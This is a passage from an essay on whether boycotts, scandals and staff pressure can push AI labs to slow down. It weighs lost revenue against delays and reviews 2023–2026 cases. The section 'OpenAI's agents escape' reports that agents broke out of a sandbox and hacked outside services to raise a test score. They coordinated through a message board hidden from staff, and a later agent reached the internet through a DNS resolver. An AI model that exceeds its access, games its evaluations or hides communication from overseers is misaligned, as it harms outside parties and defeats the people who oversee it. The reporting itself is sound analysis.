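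The number tends to become more impressive as people repeat it. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reports that 2.5 million people took some action and that 1.5 million of them cancelled paid subscriptions. Farrant describes the 1.5 million differently. A later article about the movement, *Raving Against the Machine*, says it got more than four million people to cancel their subscriptions.

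OpenAI's own figures provide only a weak check. *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), which OpenAI published on 27 February, reported more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers. OpenAI gave the same round numbers on 31 March. If 2.5 million subscribers had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost about 5 percent of the total. It could have replaced them within the month, since January and February were on course to be its best months ever for new subscribers. The total could also have fallen from 53 million to 51 million and still been reported as "more than 50 million".

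### From participants to dollars

Suppose that all 2.5 million participants had been paying $20 a month and stayed away for a year. OpenAI would lose

2.5 million × $20 × 12 = $600 million

In the worked example, that is worth about one day of delay. If investors value the company at 20 times its yearly sales, and take $20 off its value for every dollar of sales lost, the same boycott costs $12 billion, or about three weeks of delay.

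The table also includes two lower guesses. The first is based on MediaPost's figure of 1.5 million cancellations, taken at face value. The second assumes that participants were no more likely to be subscribers than ChatGPT users in general, about one in 18 of whom paid. The second guess is probably too low, because the campaign was aimed at subscribers.

| Who had been paying | A year's lost sales | Worth a delay of | Loss at 20 times sales | Worth a delay of |
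|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2.5 million | $600 million | 1 day | $12 billion | 3 weeks |
| 1.5 million | $360 million | 16 hours | $7.2 billion | 13 days |
| One in 18 | $33 million | 1½ hours | $670 million | 1 day |

Whether to value the lost customers at a year's sales or a multiple of sales depends on a guess about how long they stay away and what they would have been worth later. If they return within a year, OpenAI loses at most a year's sales. Investors pay 20 times sales for a company because they expect it to last and grow, so the multiple is right only if the lost customers never return, nobody replaces them, and their spending would have grown along with the rest of the business. Most of the boycotts of ordinary companies that researchers have studied wore off in weeks, which favours the lower figure, though the Bud Light boycott lasted longer.

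The estimate also depends on the choice of multiple. At the end of March, OpenAI (2026) reported sales of $2 billion a month and a valuation of $852 billion, or about 35 times a year's sales. At that multiple, the $600 million from lost subscribers becomes $21 billion, which is worth almost six weeks of delay. In November, the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion with annual sales of about $50 billion, a multiple of 25. At that multiple, the same lost subscribers would be worth four weeks.

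Multiplying OpenAI's lost sales by 35 and comparing the result with the prize for winning the race also counts part of that prize twice, because the company's valuation already includes the hope that it will win. Losing some chatbot subscribers barely reduces that hope unless it leaves the company short of money or computing power. If two thirds of the $852 billion valuation came from that hope, ordinary sales would be worth only about 12 times their yearly value.

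When a subscriber leaves, OpenAI loses less profit than revenue because it no longer pays for the computing power that person would have used. Free users who leave may save it money at first, although they now bring in some revenue too, since ChatGPT began testing advertisements in early 2026. But OpenAI's leaders may care more about a subscriber who moves to Claude, whose fees then help fund a rival's research, than about one who gives up chatbots.

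The leaders' beliefs can also shorten the delay that $12 billion is worth. With a one-point belief gap and a $100 trillion catastrophe, the delay falls from three weeks to 11 days. With a ten-point gap, it falls to two days.

This does not mean that the boycott could have secured a three-week delay. The participants were angry about surveillance, weapons and political donations, and hardly any of them would have resubscribed because OpenAI trained its next model three weeks late. A delay would therefore have saved OpenAI almost none of the revenue it lost to the boycott. The conversion shows how large a boycott demanding a delay would have to be.

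The $600 million is three times the maximum value of the Pentagon deal, yet OpenAI kept the deal. Either far fewer than 2.5 million people were paying, or the company's leaders expected most of them to return, or they valued their standing with the government at far more than the contract was worth.

### What showed up in OpenAI's accounts

The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* asked how many people would have to quit before the loss was visible in OpenAI's revenue. If 2.5 million subscribers had cancelled, the company would have lost $50 million a month, or 2.5 percent of its revenue that March. A loss of that size would be hard to detect in the accounts of a company whose sales almost tripled in a year.

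OpenAI's sales did grow slowly that spring. Third-quarter sales were $10 billion, nearly 50 percent more than in the second quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Second-quarter sales were therefore a little under $7 billion, or about $2.3 billion a month, not much above the figure for March. The boycott may have contributed to the slow growth, but the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), reported that OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in coding and among large businesses. Those customers have different reasons for buying than someone on a $20 plan. OpenAI also missed a target of one billion weekly users, but the deadline was the end of 2025, two months before the Pentagon deal.

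OpenAI's sales then surged in the summer and stalled again. Annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and revenue for the quarter was running nearly 20 percent below the company's internal projections (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026)). Nobody could isolate the effect of a boycott in March, because price cuts, new models and Anthropic's gains and setbacks came in between.

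User numbers are just as ambiguous. ChatGPT passed one billion monthly users in May, but its share of the chatbot audience fell below half for the first time in March and was 46.4 percent in May. Claude had 10.3 percent by then, but Google's Gemini had 27.7 percent, according to TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?*. Google had no part in the quarrel over the Pentagon deal. Huang attributes much of Gemini's growth to its place on Android phones, so ChatGPT would probably have lost share even without a boycott.

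Investors did not visibly react either. OpenAI was valued at $730 billion on 27 February, excluding the money it was raising, and at $852 billion on 31 March, including it. The $122 billion difference equals the amount raised, so investors who joined after the boycott began paid the same price as those who joined before. But $110 billion was already in place when OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, so the unchanged price is weak evidence of what investors thought of the boycott.

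OpenAI could have lost between a few tens of millions and several hundred million dollars without the loss showing in these published figures. Its leaders can see daily cancellations and the reasons people give for them, and a campaigner could get a better estimate from a sympathetic employee who can see the same data.

### Gag clauses, Grok and Character.AI

OpenAI gave way more completely in May 2024, when hardly any customers were involved. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said within a day or so that he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Less than a week later, the company dropped the promise from its standard paperwork and released most former employees from it.

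Nobody measured a loss, and there may not have been much of one. But the demand didn't slow OpenAI down at all, so some bad press was enough to outweigh the small benefit of keeping former staff quiet. OpenAI also had reasons to retreat that had little to do with the public. The clause was legally doubtful, and current employees, who received much of their pay in the same shares, could see that they might be next. (Several prominent safety researchers left around the same time.)

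xAI took longer to change course over a much worse scandal. In the first days of January 2026, users of Musk's social network X were getting the company's chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real women, and in some cases of children. On 6 January xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, beating its target of $15 billion. Investors had probably committed most of that before the story broke, so the round doesn't prove that they were indifferent. At the least, the scandal didn't stop it from closing.

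Governments were more of a problem for xAI. Ofcom, the British regulator that can fine a platform up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, contacted X on 5 January. On 9 January X limited Grok's image tool on its platform to paying subscribers, which critics saw as charging for the abuse. Over the next few days Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom and California's attorney general opened formal investigations. X then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Public disgust may have moved the regulators, but the company made its changes as the threats of fines and bans grew. xAI lost a popular feature, but the changes did not slow it in the race.

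Character.AI is an example of what can happen to an AI company outside that race. Its service let people talk to invented characters, and the company was once worth more than $1 billion. In 2024 its founders went back to Google in a $2.7 billion deal, and the company stopped trying to build its own large models. Families sued it over the deaths of children who had used the service. In November 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations, a large concession for a company with so many young users. It announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In December it said a buyer had won the auction for its platform with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

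That is about a thirtieth of the earlier valuation, but not all of the difference was a reputational loss. The founders had left, the lawsuits threatened damages regardless of the company's reputation, and larger labs were offering similar conversations. Character.AI lacked a prize that might persuade investors to keep funding it through a scandal, whereas xAI had one in January and OpenAI had one in March.

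| Case and demand | Cost in speed | Measured loss | What changed | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT boycott, 2026: drop or tighten the Pentagon deal | None for the new wording | US uninstalls up 295% in a day; no public count of lost subscribers | OpenAI added limits on domestic surveillance and kept the contract | Objections from staff; the wording cost little |
| OpenAI, May 2024: stop gagging former staff | None | None measured | OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former staff | Doubtful legality; worried employees |
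| Grok, January 2026: stop making sexualised images of real people | None | None measured; xAI raised $20 billion that month | X restricted the image tool, then blocked some edits | Investigations, possible fines and national bans |
| Character.AI, 2024–2026: protect children | None, as it had left the race | From over $1 billion to a bid of just over $32 million | It barred under-18s from open-ended chat, then went bankrupt | Lawsuits, the founders' departure, larger rivals |

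## Checking the estimate against decisions that cost labs speed

Decisions that could have slowed a lab down in the race are a better check on the threshold than those boycotts and scandals, whose demands would not have slowed any lab. Google faced such a decision when ChatGPT appeared, and chose to speed up. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause. OpenAI later paused some of its training after its AI agents hacked other companies, and Anthropic delayed its next model that November.

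### Google and the $100 billion mistake

Google had a capable chatbot well before ChatGPT. Two Google engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed the company to release it. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives turned them down because the program didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. The engineers left in 2021 and founded Character.AI.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. About two weeks later, Google's staff asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, replied that Google had much more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and had to move more cautiously, according to CNBC. People trusted Google's search engine to be right, and chatbots made things up.

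The caution seems to have been real, since Google had already lost two prominent engineers and possibly a large head start because of it. But it didn't last once a rival appeared. By late December managers had declared a "code red", the New York Times reported, and in January the paper described a presentation about how Google might "recalibrate" the risk it would accept. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and began giving the public in the US and Britain access on 21 March. Some staff objected. Bloomberg reported that one employee had called Bard worse than useless on an internal forum and asked the company not to launch it.

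Between November and February, Google's leaders changed their estimate of how much they would lose by waiting, although chatbots had not become more truthful. While nobody else had a popular chatbot, Google appeared to lose little by holding its own back, so an ordinary worry about embarrassment was enough to stop a launch. That worry was no longer enough once ChatGPT had millions of users.

On 8 February Reuters pointed out a mistake in an advertisement for Bard. The ad showed a Bard answer crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 8 percent that day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion.

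If investors were punishing Google for carelessness, the fall in Alphabet's market value should have been a strong argument for delay. In the worked example, where the prize is $1 trillion and three labs start level, a lab would lose $100 billion by arriving about six and a half months late. Google opened Bard to the public six weeks after the fall.

Investors were probably more afraid that Google was losing. A wrong answer about a telescope can't be worth $100 billion, but Google's search business could be worth far more, and Microsoft had demonstrated a version of Bing with OpenAI's technology the day before. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that Google seemed to have "fallen asleep" on putting AI into search and had rushed the announcement to catch up. Microsoft's experience also suggests that errors alone didn't bother investors much. People soon found mistakes in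 the Bing demonstration too, and the chatbot went on to threaten some users and declare its love for a journalist, but Microsoft's shares had no comparable fall.

One day's share price can't show whether investors were reacting to the sloppy advertisement or to a fear that Google had fallen behind, because a sloppy advertisement is evidence of falling behind. But the give-in rule only counts losses that conceding would avoid. If investors feared that Google was too slow, holding Bard back for longer would have made things worse, so the loss, though enormous, gave nobody leverage to push for a delay.

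### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. The promise applied regardless of what competitors did.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it. Under the new version, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The new version also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were racing ahead.

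The policy's argument was that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic has kept to this view. The Deep View, quoted in a commentary on Amodei's September essay, reported that the company said a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

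Anthropic lost some of its reputation as the careful lab when it changed its main safety policy, though the change didn't slow it down. Time reported that the company was dropping the policy's central pledge. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had read a draft and worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm. Anthropic's leaders must have expected criticism like this, and they evidently thought keeping the pledge would be worse.

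The threshold formula shows why they might. The old promise set no limit on how long a pause could last. In the worked example, a lab that never arrives loses an expected prize of $333 billion, and a belief gap of one percentage point doubles that to about $670 billion. No campaign has threatened a company with losses on this scale. A pause of a known length is a much smaller commitment, so the argument about careless rivals is a weaker objection to it.

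Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon reached a crisis the same week, and it lost the contract three days after publishing the new policy. So it gave up revenue and angered the government over how customers could use its models, but it wouldn't keep a promise that might have made it fall behind the leading labs. We would expect this behavior from a leader who wants to win because a rival would be more dangerous. But one week at one company is weak evidence, and a leader who only wanted to win might also have dropped the promise. Competition explains the policy change better than reputation does, because concern for its reputation was a reason to keep the old policy.

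### OpenAI's agents escape

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its own AI agents were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, thousands of agents had escaped their sandbox, a test environment meant to be closed off from the internet, and hundreds had joined the attack. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains that the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that they also hacked four other services. They had been cooperating for months, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about.

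Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. OpenAI's account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes a partial pause. Immediately after the attack, the company stopped running frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided job by job what could restart.

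OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this later stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, but smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. OpenAI didn't answer a question about when the slowdown began, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026), but Kahn later dated the two-week pause to late July.

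The new controls soon failed. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that looks up web addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September and said it was again pausing the training of its most advanced models. This time it had teams of agents try to break out, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

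The second pause can't have lasted more than about 11 days. Together the two pauses come to 25 days at most, not counting the large run that OpenAI held back for longer. If each of those days had delayed OpenAI's arrival by a day, the pauses would have cost it about $14 billion in the worked example. The true figure is probably lower, because most research continued. OpenAI said only that the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Outside experts told Forlini that the computing power for investigating the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is trivial for a company of this size.

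Some of the lasting changes may have slowed OpenAI more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it watches. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that the company had moved 5 to 10 percent of its computing resources from training to safety, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). In Gan's example, halving the computing power for research delays a lab by about four months. A rough interpolation suggests that a permanent cut of 5 to 10 percent would delay it by nine to eighteen days, so such a cut could slow a lab about as much as a two-week halt.

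### Why OpenAI paused

OpenAI's announcement listed the Hugging Face hack as one reason for the new safeguards and Astra, an unreleased model that hadn't taken part in the attack, as the other. However, the company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". After testing Astra, OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, and the company's Preparedness Framework required it to slow development in that case until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI also told the White House that it planned to delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

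The hack is the more likely reason for the first pause, which had already begun when OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have critical capabilities. Early test results may have contributed, but Altman attributed the pause to the hack. Astra better explains why some of the slowdown lasted beyond those two weeks. In that respect, a written commitment seems to have worked, partly because it named a particular danger and would take weeks rather than years to meet. By December, a later version of Astra was OpenAI's strongest public model.

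Staff concerns may have mattered too. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Dan Shipper, who runs the technology company Every, said researchers inside the labs were seriously worried because the problem had turned out to be older and more widespread than they first thought. It also quotes an unnamed source as saying that the hack had shifted thinking across the labs. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, though it asked governments to act rather than OpenAI to stop alone.

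Bad publicity doesn't explain OpenAI's pause well, though it certainly gave the company a reason to look careful. OpenAI also had a practical reason to stop, because its agents might have attacked somebody else the following week if it had carried on training with the same sandbox. The September escape did far less known harm than the July attack, yet OpenAI still stopped running its most capable models. Reputation may help explain why the company made this public.

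### What the hack means for Tan's prediction

Tan predicts that warning shots won't deter labs from racing because the winner still takes everything. It is too simple to count OpenAI's pause as a counterexample or its quick return to training as confirmation.

OpenAI ended each pause within weeks, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic first responded that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. This fits Tan's prediction that a lab will carry on if it thinks it is safer than a rival in trouble. The evidence for Anthropic's confidence was mixed, because the British government's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

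But Tan's players deploy as if the risk didn't exist, and OpenAI didn't. One reason is that much of the harm from the hack fell on OpenAI itself. The company had to go through months of records and inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Australian government complained that OpenAI had taken 84 days to report a breach of the national health-care system. Private harms like these don't cancel out in Tan's model, whereas a shared catastrophe does. A small disaster that can be traced to a lab can therefore restrain it even when the thought of human extinction doesn't.

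The other reason is that the hack showed OpenAI's leaders that their sandboxes, which they could believe in before July, didn't work. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later disclosed that they had found further flaws in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. Leaders who discover flaws like these should expect a few weeks of repairs to reduce the risk by more than they had thought, which raises the safety gain from a delay without changing the prize.

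The case supports a narrower version of Tan's claim. A warning shot probably won't end the race, but it can stop a lab while the lab repairs what failed. Two pauses at one company don't show how it would respond to a failure that took a year to fix.

### Anthropic delays a model without an incident

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the files needed to copy it, and to improve its alignment. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused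 the general release of new advanced models to let its safety and security measures catch up. Customers kept access to the models they already had during the pause.

Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. He said Anthropic had acted "proactively", to hold itself to a higher standard. That may well be true of Anthropic's own systems, but an incident elsewhere had clearly influenced him. In his September essay, Amodei had argued that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face hack had happened to it. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. Anthropic's delay came three months after the essay and looks like what he had recommended.

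How much Anthropic gave up is disputed. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", partly because American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, while the AI Futures Project put the delay to dangerous capabilities at two or three days. They can both be right, because six weeks is a large part of the gap between two labs' release dates, but research continues while pretraining is on hold. Lifland thinks Anthropic's 14-day waiting rule would matter more if the company kept it up as AI took over the research, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

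None of these estimates covers the 100 staff. If they were among the people best at making models more capable, moving them could slow Anthropic more than postponing one training run would. Rojas doesn't say how large their teams were or how long they would be away, so there is no way to estimate the length of the delay.

Outsiders disagreed about what the delay meant. Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction, but thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown and that AI research should pause as soon as possible. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was "safety-washing". The reader suggested that Anthropic might have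 finished pretraining one set of models and be ready to spend the next six weeks on later stages of training, and so be giving up nothing. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement to hide that it was racing ahead, somebody inside would probably expose it.

Anthropic could answer the suspicion with evidence, because outside evaluators now work inside the company and could in principle confirm what the idle computing power was doing. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is sceptical of such arrangements. He points out that the banking supervisors Amodei takes as a model are effective only because a government can impose serious penalties on the bank. Evaluators without that power couldn't make a lab prolong a real delay, though they could still catch a fake one.

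Conviction best explains the delay, but other circumstances made it easier to act on. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so it was in no immediate danger of running out of money. Pressure on the industry had been increasing since the summer. Power was also about to change hands in Washington, and calls for new restrictions were growing (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company that wants to influence a law on slowing down has a reason to show that it can slow down itself.

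OpenAI's troubles also made the delay cheaper. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that safety problems had already delayed OpenAI by about as long that autumn. In the worked example, a lab that arrives six weeks late loses $23 billion if neither of its two rivals slows down, but only about $12 billion if one of them is also six weeks late. Even without this calculation, Anthropic's leaders could have seen that their closest competitor was busy repairing its sandboxes.

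### What four decisions can show

| Decision | Cost in time | Reason given at the time | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google holds back its chatbots, then launches Bard in 2023 | An unknown head start, lost by waiting | Wrong answers would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's | Reputation until ChatGPT appeared, then fear of falling behind |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | None, and it escaped a possible open-ended delay | Less careful rivals would set the pace | Competition, seen through a belief that rivals are more dangerous |
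| OpenAI pauses some training, July to October 2026 | At most 25 days of pauses, plus a longer hold on its largest run | Weak containment and Astra's hacking abilities | The hack and the flaws it exposed |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | Six weeks on the calendar, perhaps two or three days in capabilities | A higher standard of safety and security | Conviction, at a moment when delay was cheap |

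These decisions refute the strongest version of the argument, that labs can't give up any time. Two labs gave up time even though no law or agreement with their rivals required it. Leaders of both companies had endorsed the view that one lab could do little by slowing down alone, so their statements about racing were a poor guide to whether they would accept a few weeks' delay.

We can't infer how high the threshold is from these decisions, because the delays were so short. A leader with a belief gap of ten percentage points should be among the hardest to slow down. In the worked example, arriving two and a half days late would cost that leader about $15 billion. If the loss from a catastrophe is $100 trillion, the delay would be worthwhile if it made the lab's own system 0.05 percentage points safer. A delay this short would therefore make sense whether Anthropic's leaders had an enormous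 saviour premium or none at all.

The decisions also don't measure what campaigners could achieve. None of them involved people outside a lab demanding a particular delay, threatening a loss if the lab refused, and offering to lift the threat if it agreed. Public anger over the hack may have affected how long OpenAI waited or how much it disclosed, but the hack alone gave the company enough reason to stop. We also know about these pauses because the companies announced them. A lab that had a similar incident and kept training would have little reason to say so, so incidents probably cause pauses less often than the record suggests.

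Amodei said that Anthropic would postpone pretraining again if necessary. If it does so in January because its security still falls short, while OpenAI is training at full speed and investors are waiting for the first results since the share sale, the second delay would be much stronger evidence than the first.

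## Choosing pressure that affects a lab's place in the race

In 2023, the former Humane League campaigner commented on Jamie Harris's post about lessons from other social movements, worrying that a lab would lose too much by giving in to pressure. Harris replied that if falling slightly behind could ruin a lab, then anything that might slow it by a few months would be a surprisingly strong threat. Harris suggested tailoring the threat to the company, whether that meant lost sales, bad publicity, harsh regulation or wasted time.

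The campaigner accepted the point and became much less certain that no disruption could cost a lab enough to make it act on safety.

### Threatening delay to win a delay

In the worked example, leaders with a ten-point belief gap lose about $250 billion by arriving six weeks late. No boycott of a lab has come anywhere near that. But suppose that holding out would also make the lab late. The leaders would then multiply both delays by the same prize and the same saviour premium, so neither affects the comparison. Leaving aside direct costs and any safety gain, they should concede if

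q × Δp(threat) ≥ Δp(demand)

where each Δp is the fall in the lab's chance of winning, and q is how much conceding lowers the probability that the threatened delay happens.

The table gives the value of q at which a threat balances a demand for a six-week delay, for three level labs.

| Threatened delay | κ = 0.0075 | κ = 0.075 | κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 47% | 57% |
| 6 months | 23% | 25% | 43% |
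| 12 months | 12% | 14% | 40% |

At Gan's main value of κ, a one-in-four chance of a six-month delay is enough to make a lab accept a six-week delay, whether its leaders think the prize is worth $100 billion or $10 trillion. In a race close to winner-take-all, the six-month delay has to be more likely, because a lab that agrees to arrive six weeks late gives up much of its chance of winning.

So Harris's reply holds if two conditions are met. First, the loss must fall on something the lab needs to build its next model, such as researchers, computing power, capital or government permission. Losing a few hundred million dollars in subscriptions hardly slows a company that can raise $122 billion. Second, conceding must stop the loss, since otherwise q is zero.

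### The staff who threatened to leave

The clearest case of such a threat came from OpenAI's employees. The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. According to the letter, the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. But the board gave way, and Altman returned five days after his dismissal, following pressure from employees and investors (Fortune, 2025). Most of the directors who had voted against him left.

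The letter met both conditions. Almost everyone who could build OpenAI's next model might have left, and the board could have prevented it with one decision. The threat was also believable because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, quickly negotiated Altman's return amid fears that the company could split.

But the employees weren't asking OpenAI to slow down. Conceding kept the company together and restored its chief executive, so it didn't delay the lab's work. Many employees also had money at stake in a planned share sale. The case shows how much power a lab's staff have when nearly all of them act together, but they might not unite behind a delay that would reduce the value of their shares. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition didn't test this, because nobody who signed it was threatening to quit.

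A threat to quit by far fewer than 90 percent of the staff might be enough to win a slowdown. Suppose a lab has 18 months of research left, and losing some share of its researchers cuts its speed by the same share. If 7 percent left, the lab would finish about six weeks late. Refusing a demand for a six-week delay would then set the lab back as much as agreeing to it, if the leaders were sure that those researchers would leave if refused and stay if the lab agreed. If the leaders thought there was only an even chance of the researchers leaving, about 14 percent would have to make the threat.

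These figures are rough because a lab can hire replacements and some researchers matter far more than others. The departure of several researchers from Google DeepMind in 2026 was enough to raise doubts about whether Alphabet could stay at the forefront, according to *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026).

The threat may also be weakening. Staff at AI companies told CNN that they expect to have less leverage as AI gets better at improving itself, and a researcher who had recently left one of the companies explained that models could replace many of them. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes the report. If the staff are right, employees who intend to make a demand have a reason to make it soon.

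### Recruits who say why they went elsewhere

Labs also compete for recruits. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why they chose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

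This threat is small, but it directly affects a lab's place in the race. Only the gaps between labs count in Gan's lottery, so a researcher who joins a rival hurts a lab twice, by not helping it and by helping the rival. The lab also learns exactly what it would have to change, and it can still win the next recruit.

Amodei gives no figures, though, and he is describing the success of his own strategy. Rivals could probably copy many such practices without slowing down. Recruits also can't reward a practice that no lab has adopted. If every lab is racing, a candidate can't mention a competing offer from one that isn't.

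### The resignations of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with everyone's lives. He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He kept his shares in OpenAI, his former employer. Within about ten days, his post had more than 170 million views, and dozens of people in the industry had publicly supported it. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1 percent better chance of surviving.

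David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company after three and a half years. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and then fixing what goes wrong guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

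Five days later Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, told staff who truly prioritise safety that it was time to leave the frontier companies. Bengio's *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026) accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all insiders' access to information and resources. But he thinks safety work at the labs isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He offered his nonprofit, LawZero, as an alternative. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

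It is hard to find a decision that these departures changed. By mid-September Altman and Musk had agreed to Amodei's proposal to put independent watchdogs inside the labs, and CNN described staff as a source of much of the pressure on the companies at the time. That is some evidence that staff had influence, but the proposal came from Amodei himself, and letting watchdogs in needn't slow a lab down. Anthropic delayed pretraining 12 weeks after Coxon left. Worried staff may have made the delay more likely, though Amodei gave other reasons. Neither company has published figures that would show whether hiring became harder.

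The effect may be weak partly because a resignation is a poor threat. Coxon has already left, so the lab can't get his work back by conceding. His departure gives its leaders a reason to change course only if they think others will otherwise follow him. The 2023 letter, by contrast, came from current employees, who made a specific demand and promised to stay if the board met it. Employees can make that kind of threat without revealing anything confidential. That may be wise, since OpenAI had reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions the dismissals and says that no link to Robinson's resignation had been reported.

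### If the cautious leave and the rest race on

Many people inside the labs think leaving would make things worse. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, describes their dilemma in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). They feel they can either stop and let less conscientious people take their place, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm.

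The worry about replacement is serious. Suppose 200 of a lab's 1,000 researchers would support a slowdown, and half of them resign in protest. Supporters then fall from 20 percent of the staff to 11 percent, so the next demand from inside has less support. If the people who left worked on safety, the lab's next model may also be more dangerous, while the lab is delayed only slightly.

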